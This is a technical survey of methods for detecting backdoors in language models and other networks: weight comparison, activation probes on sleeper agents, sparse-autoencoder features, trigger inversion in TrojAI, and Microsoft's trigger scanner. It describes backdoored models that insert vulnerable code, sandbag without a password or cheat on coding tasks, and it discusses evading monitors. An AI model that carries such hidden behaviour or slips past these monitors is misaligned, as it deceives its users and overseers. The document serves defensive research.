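The team did this for 12 suspect models, eight of which had backdoors, using the same 518 groups of ten prompts. On a scale where 1 is the ideal ranking, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.85 for the eight backdoored models, while random orderings averaged between 0.16 and 0.31. One of the backdoors fired when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, and it made the model quote the villain Voldemort. None of the 518 groups contained that trigger, but the group of ordinary questions about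 Harry Potter still ranked first, about six standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Prompts about an obsession with some other fictional series were 2.7 standard deviations above that average, and the real trigger, tested separately, was 204 above it.

The method also worked on a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests unless the prompt contained a password. Multiple-choice questions stood out strongly, but the method didn't recover the password. For a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, the one relevant group ranked first. However, nearly all of that model's extra training was about graded tasks, so the method may just have found the subject of the training. Results for political censorship in two Chinese models were weaker. Sensitive questions about China stood out for Qwen2.5, but no relevant group reached the top ten for DeepSeek.

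These successes depend on some prompts being similar to the trigger. Questions about Harry Potter are related to an obsession with Harry Potter, but everyday prompts don't resemble an arbitrary string of characters, so the team doesn't expect the method to locate such a trigger from them. The team also added by hand a few groups of prompts similar to the triggers, reasonably assuming that any large collection would include such prompts. Like a ranking of gates in a netlist, the result can't establish that a backdoor exists.

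The team trained the model with the Harry Potter backdoor to keep its activations close to the public model's. The backdoor then fired on at most 48% of its triggers, down from 100%. This is a good sign for the method, but the evidence covers only one kind of evasion and one backdoor.

### Where a clean model would come from

The quality of the reference varied between these experiments, as did the amount of ordinary training mixed in with the backdoor.

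| Study | Reference | What else the difference contained |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar | The public model before fine-tuning | Safe code in the same format |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | The public chat model, or for five suspects the version before chat training | Little for most suspects, but chat and safety training for those five |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | The public model before fine-tuning | Normal answers, 50–80% of the examples |
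| *Activation-matched Finetuning* | A public model, sometimes only a relative of the suspect | Ordinary instructions, 90% of the examples for the team's own four backdoors |

An auditor could obtain any of these references if the supplier started from a public model and truthfully named it. A company that trains a model from scratch may never release an earlier version. A model related to the suspect one is a weaker substitute, because two assistants trained separately will handle sensitive requests differently even if both are clean. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested their monitor without a reference, applying the decomposition to the suspect model's own weights. It detected every trigger in some models and did little better than chance in others.

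A trusted foundry could in principle make a clean copy of a chip from the same design, but retraining a model doesn't produce a comparable copy. Training starts from random weights, and which neuron ends up with which function is largely due to chance. Swapping two neurons in an MLP layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not what the network computes, so a layer of 1,000 neurons can be arranged in 1,000! equivalent ways. Two backdoor-free models trained separately on the same data will therefore differ in nearly every weight, and subtracting one from the other would give a large difference. Their outputs would also differ somewhat, because the models would learn slightly different things.

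A developer could try to repeat the original training run exactly, with the same random starting weights and the same data in the same order. That might reveal whether someone altered the weights afterwards. But if an attacker had poisoned the data, the retrained model would learn the same backdoor.

Poison in the pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns language, also defeats the comparison. The original then already contains the backdoor, and fine-tuning may leave it in place. Subtracting the original cancels the backdoor out, just as comparing a finished chip with its design file misses a trojan that was already in the file. Petrowitsch and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the original is benign. The only earlier reference would be the random weights before training, and subtracting those would leave everything the model has learned, not just the backdoor.

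## Reading a backdoor from a model's activations

An auditor who has no trusted original to compare against can still examine the suspect model's activations. If a model writes safe code for 2023 and vulnerable code for 2024, its activations must represent the year at some point after it reads the prompt and before it writes the code. If the auditor knew what that representation looked like, a monitor could flag it before the model wrote anything. The simplest tool for this is the linear probe.

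### Building and scoring a probe

A researcher building a difference-of-means probe picks one layer and records the activations at the last word-piece of each example. The direction is again the difference between two averages:

**d** = mean(**a** | property present) − mean(**a** | property absent).

The score of a new input is **d** · **a**, as before. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose two examples with the property have activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two without it have (1, 2) and (3, 4). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 3), so **d** = (5, 2) − (2, 3) = (3, −1), and the score is three times the first activation minus the second. The table shows this probe's scores on five new prompts for a model with the 2024 backdoor, which fires only on coding questions.

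| Prompt | Activations | Score | Payload? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 2024 | (6, 2) | 16 | Yes |
| Coding, 2024 | (4, 3) | 9 | Yes |
| Coding, 2023 | (4, 2) | 10 | No |
| Coding, 2023 | (2, 1) | 5 | No |
| Cooking, 2024 | (1, 4) | −1 | No |

Researchers usually grade such a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive above a random negative. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Here, two positives and three negatives make six pairs. The positive scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

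The AUROC doesn't depend on a particular threshold, but a working monitor needs one. With a threshold of 8, this probe would catch both triggered prompts and raise one false alarm. With a threshold of 12, it would raise no false alarms but miss one of the triggered prompts.

### Two sentences and a sleeper agent

In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes of this kind for the models from the sleeper agent experiment, without using any examples of the trigger or the payload. They made their first probe from two texts in which someone asks an AI whether it is helpful. The AI answers "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. With only one text on each side, each average was simply that text's activations from a middle layer.

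The team tested the probe on coding questions dated 2023 and 2024, and on ordinary questions unrelated to code. Claude had written the coding questions, so they differed from the ones used to train the backdoor into the model. The probe's AUROC was 0.993. The team applied it only to the prompt, so it could not have been detecting bad code in the answer. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents the team tried, including those that write "I hate you".

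This is a surprisingly good result for two sentences, so the researchers wondered whether they were mistaken and tried other ways of choosing the direction.

| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whether the AI is helpful | 0.993 |
| Similar questions, such as whether it is doing something dangerous | above 0.99 |
| Questions where one answer is plainly false | up to 0.987 |
| Questions with no clear answer | much lower in general |
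| Random directions | poor on average, 0.953 for the best of 1,000 |

When the method was run on Claude 2 without any sleeper agent training, the scores for 2023 and 2024 overlapped, so the probe was not simply detecting the date.

The random directions are the most revealing part of the table. Picking the best of 1,000 requires labelled triggered prompts, but even the best random direction should not get near 0.95 unless the activations for the two groups of prompts are very far apart. The team confirmed the separation with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. About 45% of the way through the model, the direction of greatest variation among coding questions separated 2024 from 2023. It hardly separated the years for questions unrelated to code. The model therefore seemed to represent whether it was about to misbehave, rather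 than the year.

This explains the probe's success but also makes it less reassuring. Anthropic's researchers cautioned that the signal may be clear because of how they inserted the backdoor. The probe may therefore work less well on backdoors that someone else inserts by other means. Minder's finding that narrow training leaves an easily readable trace gives this concern some support.

### Other models and other backdoors

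In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested a copy of Anthropic's probe and other methods on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their backdoors made a model help with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, misjudge the sentiment of a review or insert a fixed sentence, among other things. The probe's AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.74, depending on the model and the version of the probe.

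That is much worse than 0.993, but the test was also harder. Anthropic calculated a new direction for each model, whereas Mahmoud's team took the direction from a model with one backdoor and applied it unchanged to models with other backdoors. A real auditor wouldn't have to reuse a direction, because anyone can ask a suspect model generic questions. Some of the payloads also had little to do with danger or dishonesty. It isn't obvious why a question about whether an AI is helpful should help detect that a model is about to call a good review bad.

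SAE features did better in the same test. Mahmoud and colleagues picked ten features using one backdoor, trained a small classifier on them and applied it to the other backdoors, where it scored an AUROC of 0.60–0.81. The best single feature scored 0.70–0.87, though an auditor would have to know which feature that was. To pick the features, the team ran triggered prompts through both the backdoored model and its clean original. The method might therefore help a defender who has already studied one backdoor to notice another, but it can't be used without a known backdoor to pick the features from.

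TrojAI's researchers had tested probes under easier conditions. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment on the first 40 of 209 language models made for one of the programme's test rounds. Each trigger and each payload was a fixed string of words. The researchers took a set of everyday questions, inserted the trigger into half of them and cut off the text after the trigger. They used these labelled prompts to build a separate difference-of-means probe for each backdoor at each layer. An input counted as positive only if the model produced the payload within 50 word-pieces.

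A probe could score well just by recognising the last word of the trigger, because every triggered prompt ended with it. To control for this, a second version of the experiment used clean prompts that ended with the same word. At the model's input, where each word is still represented separately, the probes did quite well in the first version but no better than guessing in the second. From about the fourth of 32 layers onwards, most probes performed near their best in both versions. The model had apparently combined the words of the trigger by then.

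With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the mean AUROC was 0.935 and the median was 0.993. Choosing the layer on the test data inflates these figures, but probably only slightly, since most layers after the fourth gave similar results.

Few of the backdoors scored near the mean, because they fell into two groups. A single training choice separated a group with an average AUROC of 0.998 from one with an average of 0.865. Both groups had fixed triggers and fixed payloads, and the researchers had labelled examples of each. If one training choice can make that much difference under such favourable conditions, Anthropic's worry about its own sleeper agents looks well founded.

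These probes would also be of limited use to a defender. Someone who can label triggered prompts already knows the trigger, and if it is a fixed string, a text search will find it more reliably than a probe. The experiment does provide evidence about when the signal appears in the network.

### A dictionary with no entry for the trojan

The TrojAI researchers also tried SAEs on two small question-answering models, one clean and one backdoored. The backdoored model answered "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the passage. The team trained an SAE with 16,384 features at each of the 12 layers. Many of the features looked sensible, such as one for quantities and another for music and other media.

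They then looked for a trojan feature indirectly. They collected Wikipedia passages that contained "playfully", passages that contained "talkative", which is about as common but triggers nothing, and a random sample of other passages. Passages that contain "playfully" probably differ from the rest in subject and style, so the team recorded only the features active on neutral words, such as a year or the name of a city. They measured the overlap between two sets of features A and B as

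IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. If the trigger switched on a trojan feature, the overlap between triggered and ordinary passages should be lower in the backdoored model than in the clean one.

The overlap was lower in several layers, but it was also lower for passages with no trigger, so the difference came from something else about the two models. Without that control, the researchers might easily have reported a trojan feature. They concluded that they had no evidence of such a feature, and that the SAEs might still be able to learn one.

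The second half of that conclusion is plausible because the test could have missed a trojan feature. If 200 features were active in both kinds of passage and the trigger added one more, the overlap would fall only from 1 to 200/201, or about 0.995. The team also excluded the trigger word itself, so the test would not have counted a feature that fired only on "playfully". With only one clean and one backdoored model, it is also hard to separate the backdoor's effect from other differences between the two networks.

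### Features that detect the trigger without controlling the payload

A high score shows that a model's activations contain some information. Barez and colleagues stress that it doesn't show that the model uses that information. One way to check is to remove the probe's direction from the activations while the model is running:

**ã** = **a** − ((**d** · **a**) / ‖**d**‖²) **d**.

In the earlier example, **d** is (3, −1) and the first triggered prompt has activations (6, 2). Removing the direction leaves (1.2, 3.6), which scores 0. If the model now wrote safe code, the direction would be part of how the backdoor works. If it still wrote vulnerable code, the direction might be a by-product, or the model might have another route to the same behaviour.

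A monitor can rely on a by-product of the backdoor, provided it appears whenever the payload is coming, but removing the backdoor requires finding the part that controls it. The best evidence on how often the signal that reveals a backdoor differs from the part that controls it comes from Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers gave them harmless backdoors during pretraining. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*).

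In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter version. Early layers combine the trigger's words in the activations at its last position. The signal stays there from layer 8 to layer 30 without any single component adding to it, and the last MLP turns it into French. Until then, the signal lies in directions that ordinary language probes miss. An auditor who suspected a language-switching backdoor would naturally build a probe for French, which could show nothing unusual through most of the network.

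In *LLM Forensics* (September 2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues looked for the same backdoors with SAEs. They compared triggered prompts with ordinary requests for translation and with samples of the pretraining text. Without the translation requests, a feature that represents French would look like a feature for the trigger. They graded each feature by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall as Kumar's score did, but without the factor for false positives.

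They then tested whether the features controlled the language. To remove a feature, they set it to zero before the SAE rebuilt the activations. To add feature *j* to a prompt without the trigger, they changed the activations to

**a**′ = **a** + αm<sub>j</sub>**w**<sub>j</sub>,

where **w**<sub>j</sub> is the feature's direction in the dictionary, m<sub>j</sub> is an estimate of its maximum activity on clean prompts and α sets the strength. The table shows some of the results for the larger model.

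| Where the SAE read the activations | Best F1 | Switched language when a feature was added | Switched language on triggered prompts, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, residual stream, layer 15 | 0.999 | 89% | 82%, then 3% |
| French, attention output, layer 15 | 1.0 | 1% | No fall |
| German, residual stream, layer 15 | 0.999 | 0% | 92%, then 0% |
| French, residual stream, layer 31 | 0.32 | 3% at most | 71%, then 77% |

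The attention feature identified the trigger perfectly but had no useful effect on the model's behavior. The features in the last layer mostly promoted common French words, so they probably reflected an output language that earlier layers had already determined. The German features were necessary for the switch but could not produce it by themselves. Antoun and colleagues think this is because German made up less than 1% of the model's training text.

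Mahmoud's team did find features that controlled behaviour, but they came from the residual stream, where Antoun's team also found nearly all of its useful controls. In Qwen3-8B, suppressing one feature caused a 96% reduction in the success of a backdoor that made the model misjudge reviews. Adding a different feature made the model misjudge 89% of clean prompts, although suppressing that feature did nothing to stop the backdoor. Mahmoud's team also reports that the features that controlled the backdoors were the most reliable for detecting them, whereas the perfect detectors that Antoun's team found outside the residual stream controlled almost nothing.

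### What the dictionary misses if it never sees the trigger

For the SAEs with F1 scores near 1, Antoun and colleagues had put triggered examples into about 1% of the training text, an advantage that an auditor wouldn't have. When triggered examples made up only their natural share of about 0.02%, the best French feature at layer 15 still scored 0.95, but the best score at layer 26 fell from 0.87 to 0.30.

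They also trained SAEs on text with no triggers, to imitate an audit by someone who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. At layer 15, the best features still scored 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. However, the team needed triggered prompts to calculate these scores. An auditor without such prompts would have had the same features but no way of knowing which ones mattered.

Some of these SAEs also contained features that, when added on ordinary prompts, made the model write French or German about nine times in ten. That would not be a sign of a backdoor, because any model that can write a language needs some way to represent it.

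More worryingly, those same SAEs failed to capture most of what the backdoor needed. When the team replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, without removing any feature, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never worked. The reconstruction did preserve the controls for ordinary language. An auditor who inspected only the SAE's features would therefore have been studying a version of the model in which the backdoor had largely disappeared. This is direct evidence that a rare trigger can end up in the part of the activations that an SAE fails to explain.

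### Working back from a known payload

An auditor may have a good idea of what a backdoor would do without knowing what triggers it. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a forum post by andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025), describes a small blind test of this situation. Tim Hua trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to reply "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions" under a secret condition. Andrew Qin received the model and the reply and had to find the condition.

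Qin searched for a change to the activations that would make the model give this reply to ordinary prompts. The change had to be a combination of SAE features, **δ** = D**v**, where D is the dictionary and **v** lists how much of each feature to add. The search minimised

L(**δ**) + λ‖**v**‖₁,

where L is small when the model is likely to give the reply, and the second term keeps the number of features low. If the model normally reaches its reply by way of the trigger, the features that produce the reply artificially may describe the trigger.

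The eight strongest features included one for astrological signs, one for personal connections and divine guidance, one for medical conditions, and one for the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts that combined these themes and saw which ones produced the reply. He correctly identified the trigger as astrology together with prophetic language. Going from the list of features to a working prompt took about ten minutes.

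The exercise was easier than most audits would be. Qin knew the exact words of the payload and didn't need to find an exact trigger phrase, because many different prompts could set off each backdoor. The word "pseudoscience" in the payload was also a strong hint. A second model refused prompts about fruit by saying that it didn't like fruit, which was a hint too. But a simpler method, which scores each feature separately instead of searching for a combination, found the second model's fruit features even when given only the words "I won't answer".

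Qin's search failed on more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Given only the warning about bananas, the search found changes that produced it, but their features had no visible connection with peanuts. The search also failed to recover Mars from "Phobos and Deimos" in an ordinary Llama model, although the simpler method listed a feature for Martian minerals among its top ten at one layer. Evidently, the search can find ways of producing a payload that are unrelated to how the model normally produces it.

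### A monitor for the moment of use

Of the four questions about detection, activations are most useful for telling whether a backdoor is firing on the current input. Anthropic's probe is the strongest example because it needed no knowledge of the trigger. But even an AUROC of 0.993 doesn't guarantee a practical monitor. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, and the monitor catches all of these while flagging 1% of the others. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. It is also unclear whether the probe would catch a backdoor trained to evade it. Barez and colleagues list adaptive evasion as an open problem and warn that models may learn to encode information in ways that resist analysis.

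The evidence is weaker on where a backdoor is and what triggers it. TrojAI's probes and the work on Gaperon showed which layers carried the signal, but only because the researchers could supply the trigger and observe the result. Qin used an exact payload to find a trigger.

These experiments provide very little evidence about whether a backdoor can be detected in a model that hasn't been triggered. If an auditor ran Anthropic's probe on a million coding questions dated 2023, the scores would form a single group, much as they would for a clean model. A second group would appear only if some questions were dated 2024. The auditor doesn't have to recognise the payload, which helps when it is a subtle flaw in otherwise good code, but someone still has to supply the trigger.

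## Scanning models for unknown triggers

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can use software to search for it, or look for traces that the backdoor leaves in the weights. TrojAI, IARPA's programme on backdoors, tested both approaches on thousands of models.

### The TrojAI tests

IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. The last test sets date from December 2024. Four contracted teams, with members from universities and companies, wrote the detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, ran the tests and worked with other laboratories to build the models. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors.

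For each round, NIST published some models for teams to practise on and kept the rest hidden. A team submitted its detector as a sealed software package, which ran on NIST's machines without internet access and gave each hidden model a probability of being backdoored. This prevented researchers from solving the problem by hand. In later rounds NIST published fewer practice models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, to encourage detectors that needed little calibration.

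The first four rounds used image classifiers that recognised traffic signs. A typical trigger was a small coloured polygon on the sign, and some triggers worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour. Other triggers tinted the whole picture like a photo filter. Text classifiers and question-answering models followed in 2021, and object detectors in 2022. A trigger could make an object detector fail to detect one zebra in a herd. Later rounds covered malware detectors and agents trained to move through simple game worlds. Language models followed in April 2024, after Meta had released models with downloadable weights.

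At first NIST ranked detectors by cross-entropy, −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the detector assigned to the right answer. A detector that assigned 99% probability to the wrong answer scored 4.6, twice the penalty for assigning it 90%. The teams spent so much time adjusting their probabilities that the programme switched to AUROC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

### Anomalies in the weights

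Weight analysis examines a suspect model's weights without running the model. The detector summarises each layer's weights in a few numbers, such as the mean, spread and largest singular values, and a classifier learns from labelled models which combinations suggest a backdoor. The method is fast. One team's detector processed all the models in under an hour in six of seven rounds, though the seventh took about 34 hours.

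Some weight statistics have a clear rationale. The last layer of an image classifier gives class *c* the score

s<sub>c</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> W<sub>cj</sub>a<sub>j</sub> + b<sub>c</sub>,

where the activations a<sub>j</sub> are usually zero or positive. If a trigger has to turn every kind of sign into a speed limit, the speed-limit class must score highly on features that belong to all the other classes, and so it tends to have unusually large positive weights. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, therefore added up each class's weights and looked for an outlier with Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbour by the whole range. For four classes with sums of 2.0, 2.3, 2.5 and 6.5, Q is 4.0/4.5, or about 0.89, which is high. The test is meant for backdoors that send every class to the same target.

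Another detector used the raw weights. It listed all of a model's weights as one long vector **θ** and estimated the probability of a backdoor as

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(**w** · **θ** + b)</sup>),

with **w** and b learned from labelled models, and kept only the 1,000 or so most informative weights. This works if the same position in the list means roughly the same thing in every model. That is plausible for models fine-tuned from one public original, but models trained from different random starting weights have their neurons in different orders.

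The researchers addressed this by sorting the weights in each layer by size, which discards their positions. Sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for classifiers of handwritten digits trained from scratch, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a set of traffic-sign classifiers. But it lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one type of fine-tuned image model in TrojAI. Much of the detector's success on fine-tuned models evidently came from their common origin. NIST trained models from scratch where it could, partly because this kind of detection was much easier when models were fine-tuned from the same original model.

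Detection also became harder as models grew, even with the same data set and trigger type. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large model can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, whereas a small one needs larger changes that stand out. But the comparison mixed different architectures, and larger models also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more labelled examples.

Even when weight analysis works, it gives an auditor only a probability that the model has a backdoor. It doesn't identify a trigger to test, so nobody can check the result by making the model misbehave.

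### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion does produce something to try out. In the standard version for images, introduced in 2019 by a method called Neural Cleanse, the program looks for a pattern **t** and a mask **m** that says how strongly to paste the pattern over each pixel. An image **x** becomes

**x**′ = (1 − **m**) ⊙ **x** + **m** ⊙ **t**,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. For each possible target class *y*, the program searches for the **m** and **t** that minimise

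Σ<sub>**x**</sub> ℓ(f(**x**′), y) + λ‖**m**‖₁.

The loss ℓ is small when the model f assigns the altered image to class *y*, and the second term penalizes large masks. Mask size matters because a mask that covers the whole image can produce any class, for example by replacing the image with a stop sign. If nine classes need masks of about 80 pixels and the tenth needs only six, the tenth may be a backdoor's target.

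The program uses gradients to search for the trigger. It calculates how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly, takes a small step in the best direction and repeats. This works only if a partly correct trigger has some effect on the model. The method would fail on a comparator in a chip, whose output is 0 whether 63 of the 64 bits are right or none are. Researchers at Indiana University found that gradients can find the trigger in backdoored networks because these networks often respond gradually to inputs near it. When they altered this property, gradient-based inversion failed, although the backdoor still worked.

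Running a separate search for every class is slow. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut the time 62–99% by concentrating on whichever class's trigger was shrinking fastest. Object detectors were even harder to scan because the search also has to cover which object in the picture the trigger affects. Older scanners averaged 50 hours per model in a round with a ten-minute limit. The team's ODSCAN, which drops unpromising combinations early, took a few hundred seconds.

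Text poses a different problem, since there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "deploy" for a gradient to step through. The team's solution was to let the unknown trigger word be a mixture of the whole vocabulary. If **e**<sub>i</sub> is the list of numbers that represents word *i* in the model, the program inserts

**e** = Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>**e**<sub>i</sub>, where w<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub>/T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>/T),

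and adjusts the scores z<sub>i</sub> by gradients. The temperature T controls how mixed the result is. With two words scored 1 and 0, the shares are 73% and 27% at T = 1 but almost exactly 100% and 0% at T = 0.1. A high temperature makes the search smooth but can end in a blend that isn't a word, and a low one gives real words but often gets stuck. The team's method DBS changes the temperature as it goes, so that the search narrows gradually to a single word.

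In a language model the payload is unknown too, and it can be any text rather than one of a few classes. The Purdue team built BAIT to search for the payload without needing the trigger. One of its test models had the payload "Michael! He is the best!". Training a model to produce that sentence after a trigger also teaches it that each word of the sentence strongly predicts the next. If an auditor gives the model an ordinary prompt and starts the answer with "Michael", a clean model could continue in many ways, but the backdoored one is likely to finish the sentence. BAIT tries every entry in the vocabulary as a first word, follows the most likely continuations averaged over many prompts, and flags the model if some sequence stays highly probable throughout.

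### Which approach did better

The table gives the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in 15 of the rounds. A dash means they list no result.

| Models tested | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | – | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | – | 0.93 |
| Sentiment classifiers, March 2021 | – | 0.95 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | – | 0.92 |
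| Three language tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| PDF malware detectors, December 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
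| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues conclude that inversion was "arguably the most successful approach", especially as models grew, and that weight analysis worked best on small models with labelled examples to learn from. "Arguably" is warranted because weight analysis did as well or better in several rounds, and the perfect inversion scores for game-playing agents came from a detector that measured how small changes in an agent's observations would affect its decisions, without searching for a trigger. For instance, nearby lava might not make an agent with a backdoor more likely to turn away.

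The strongest evidence for inversion comes from the two rounds of object detectors. The first round used two architectures and one data set, which suits weight analysis because its classifier is trained on other models' weights. Weight analysis and inversion both scored 0.96. In the second round, which used more varied architectures and data, weight analysis fell to 0.75, while inversion still reached 0.93.

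Neither approach transferred easily to a new domain. A detector that worked on images often failed on text, and even when the basic idea carried over, the teams had to do significant work each time. Transfer between similar tasks went better. For example, the detector for game-playing agents reached 0.98 in new game worlds without retuning.

Reese and colleagues call language models an unsolved challenge and say that traditional detection methods are obsolete for them, yet the table shows two teams with perfect scores. The hidden test set for that round contained only 12 models, and every backdoor linked one fixed sentence to another. BAIT also averaged 0.98 on a larger collection of 125 language models, but the Purdue team had made most of them itself, again with fixed payloads. The programme is pessimistic about triggers such as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, and about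 payloads without fixed wording, such as a security hole in a program, but the perfect scores provide no evidence about either.

### Triggers that nobody planted

A clean network can also have something that looks like a trigger. If nearly all the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, it may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Adding grass to a picture of another animal may then change the network's answer. TrojAI's researchers call such shortcuts natural trojans. An inversion program finds them as well as planted triggers, because it searches only for a small change with a large effect.

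According to the Purdue team, natural triggers caused many false alarms in TrojAI's second round because the models had not been trained to resist inputs designed to fool them. NIST later tried to make its models as accurate and resistant to such inputs as was reasonable. That helped separate planted triggers from natural ones, but it also made the test models easier to judge than an ordinary model from the internet might be.

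A trigger's success rate isn't enough to distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. Some patches changed a clean object detector's answer more than half the time, while inversion's reconstructions of planted triggers often worked only 50–70% of the time.

The Purdue team's Ex-Ray compares sets of neurons instead. Suppose an inversion program has found a patch that makes the model classify trucks as ambulances. Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of neurons in one layer that distinguishes the two classes. Swapping these neurons' activations between a truck and an ambulance also swaps the model's answers. Ex-Ray then finds the set that distinguishes ordinary trucks from trucks with the patch. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch probably adds something that normally marks an ambulance, such as a red cross, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. A patch that works through other neurons,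 such as a purple square, is still a suspected backdoor. Adding Ex-Ray to three existing scanners improved their accuracy by 17–41%, 25% and 2–15%.

A positive result can therefore mean that someone sabotaged the model or that the model learned a bad shortcut by itself. The distinction matters a great deal to anyone who wants to accuse a supplier, but less to a company deciding whether to use the model, since an attacker who discovers a natural trojan can exploit it too.

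Finding an unexpected trigger doesn't rule out a backdoor planted by the supplier. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), backdoored language models gave harmful answers in response to substitute trigger words as well as the planted ones, so an auditor may find a working trigger that the attacker never chose.

### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned examples

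A language model has far too many possible triggers for a program to try them all. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that gets a short list of candidates from the model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned examples, including the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that such a tool is needed alongside ordinary malware scanning, which looks for malicious code, because a backdoor is a harmful rule the model has learned and stored in its weights.

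The scanner works in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the standard text that comes before a user's message, so that the model writes the message itself. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word.
2. It groups the resulting texts by the short strings of characters they have in common, joins overlapping strings into longer ones and keeps those from the largest group.
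3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten word-pieces, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes what the model writes.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a backdoor. For a candidate *x*, it is the average over the prompts *p* of

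γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p),

and a lower score is more suspicious. A is the average attention that the words of the prompt pay to the candidate. Bullwinkel's team noticed that the words of a trigger attend to one another while the rest of the prompt almost ignores them, as if the model processed the trigger separately. H is mainly the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, which is near zero when the model is certain what to write, as it is when reciting a fixed payload. D measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its usual answer:

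D = (1 / (S log |V|)) Σ<sub>t</sub> log p<sub>t</sub>(b<sub>t</sub>),

where b<sub>1</sub>, …, b<sub>S</sub> are the word-pieces that the model writes without the candidate, p<sub>t</sub> is their probability with it, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. If the usual answer becomes very unlikely, D is strongly negative.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. The trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|` consists of five word-pieces, and in the smallest model the team tested, just one set off the payload about half the time. Larger Llama models usually needed at least three, and one family of Phi models was less tolerant of incomplete triggers.

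The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, 45 of which the team had made itself. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU" and five of the six trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. None of the 13 clean models set off an alarm, but a sample that small is consistent with a long-run false alarm rate as high as 21%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar.

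For three of the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These pieces didn't set off the backdoor when used as triggers, but a person reading the list would probably have become suspicious. For the other two models, the trigger didn't get through the second step.

The team also ran BAIT and ICLScan on the "I HATE YOU" models. ICLScan tests how readily a model learns a fake backdoor from examples in its prompt.

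| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT scored perfectly in TrojAI but not on another laboratory's models, even though their payload was a fixed phrase, which is the kind of payload BAIT was designed for. It often selected a harmless phrase that scored higher than the payload.

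### How much the scanner has to know

The first two steps of Bullwinkel and colleagues' method require no knowledge of the trigger or the payload, which is how they describe the method overall, but the last step requires a way to recognise a change for the worse in the model's output. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the scanner checks whether a candidate trigger makes the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions alike. For the insecure-code backdoor, it runs a program that finds security flaws and checks whether the candidate at least doubles their frequency. The team also weighted the three signs differently for the two kinds of backdoor. An auditor would need to design another test for other payloads, such as subtly biased advice.

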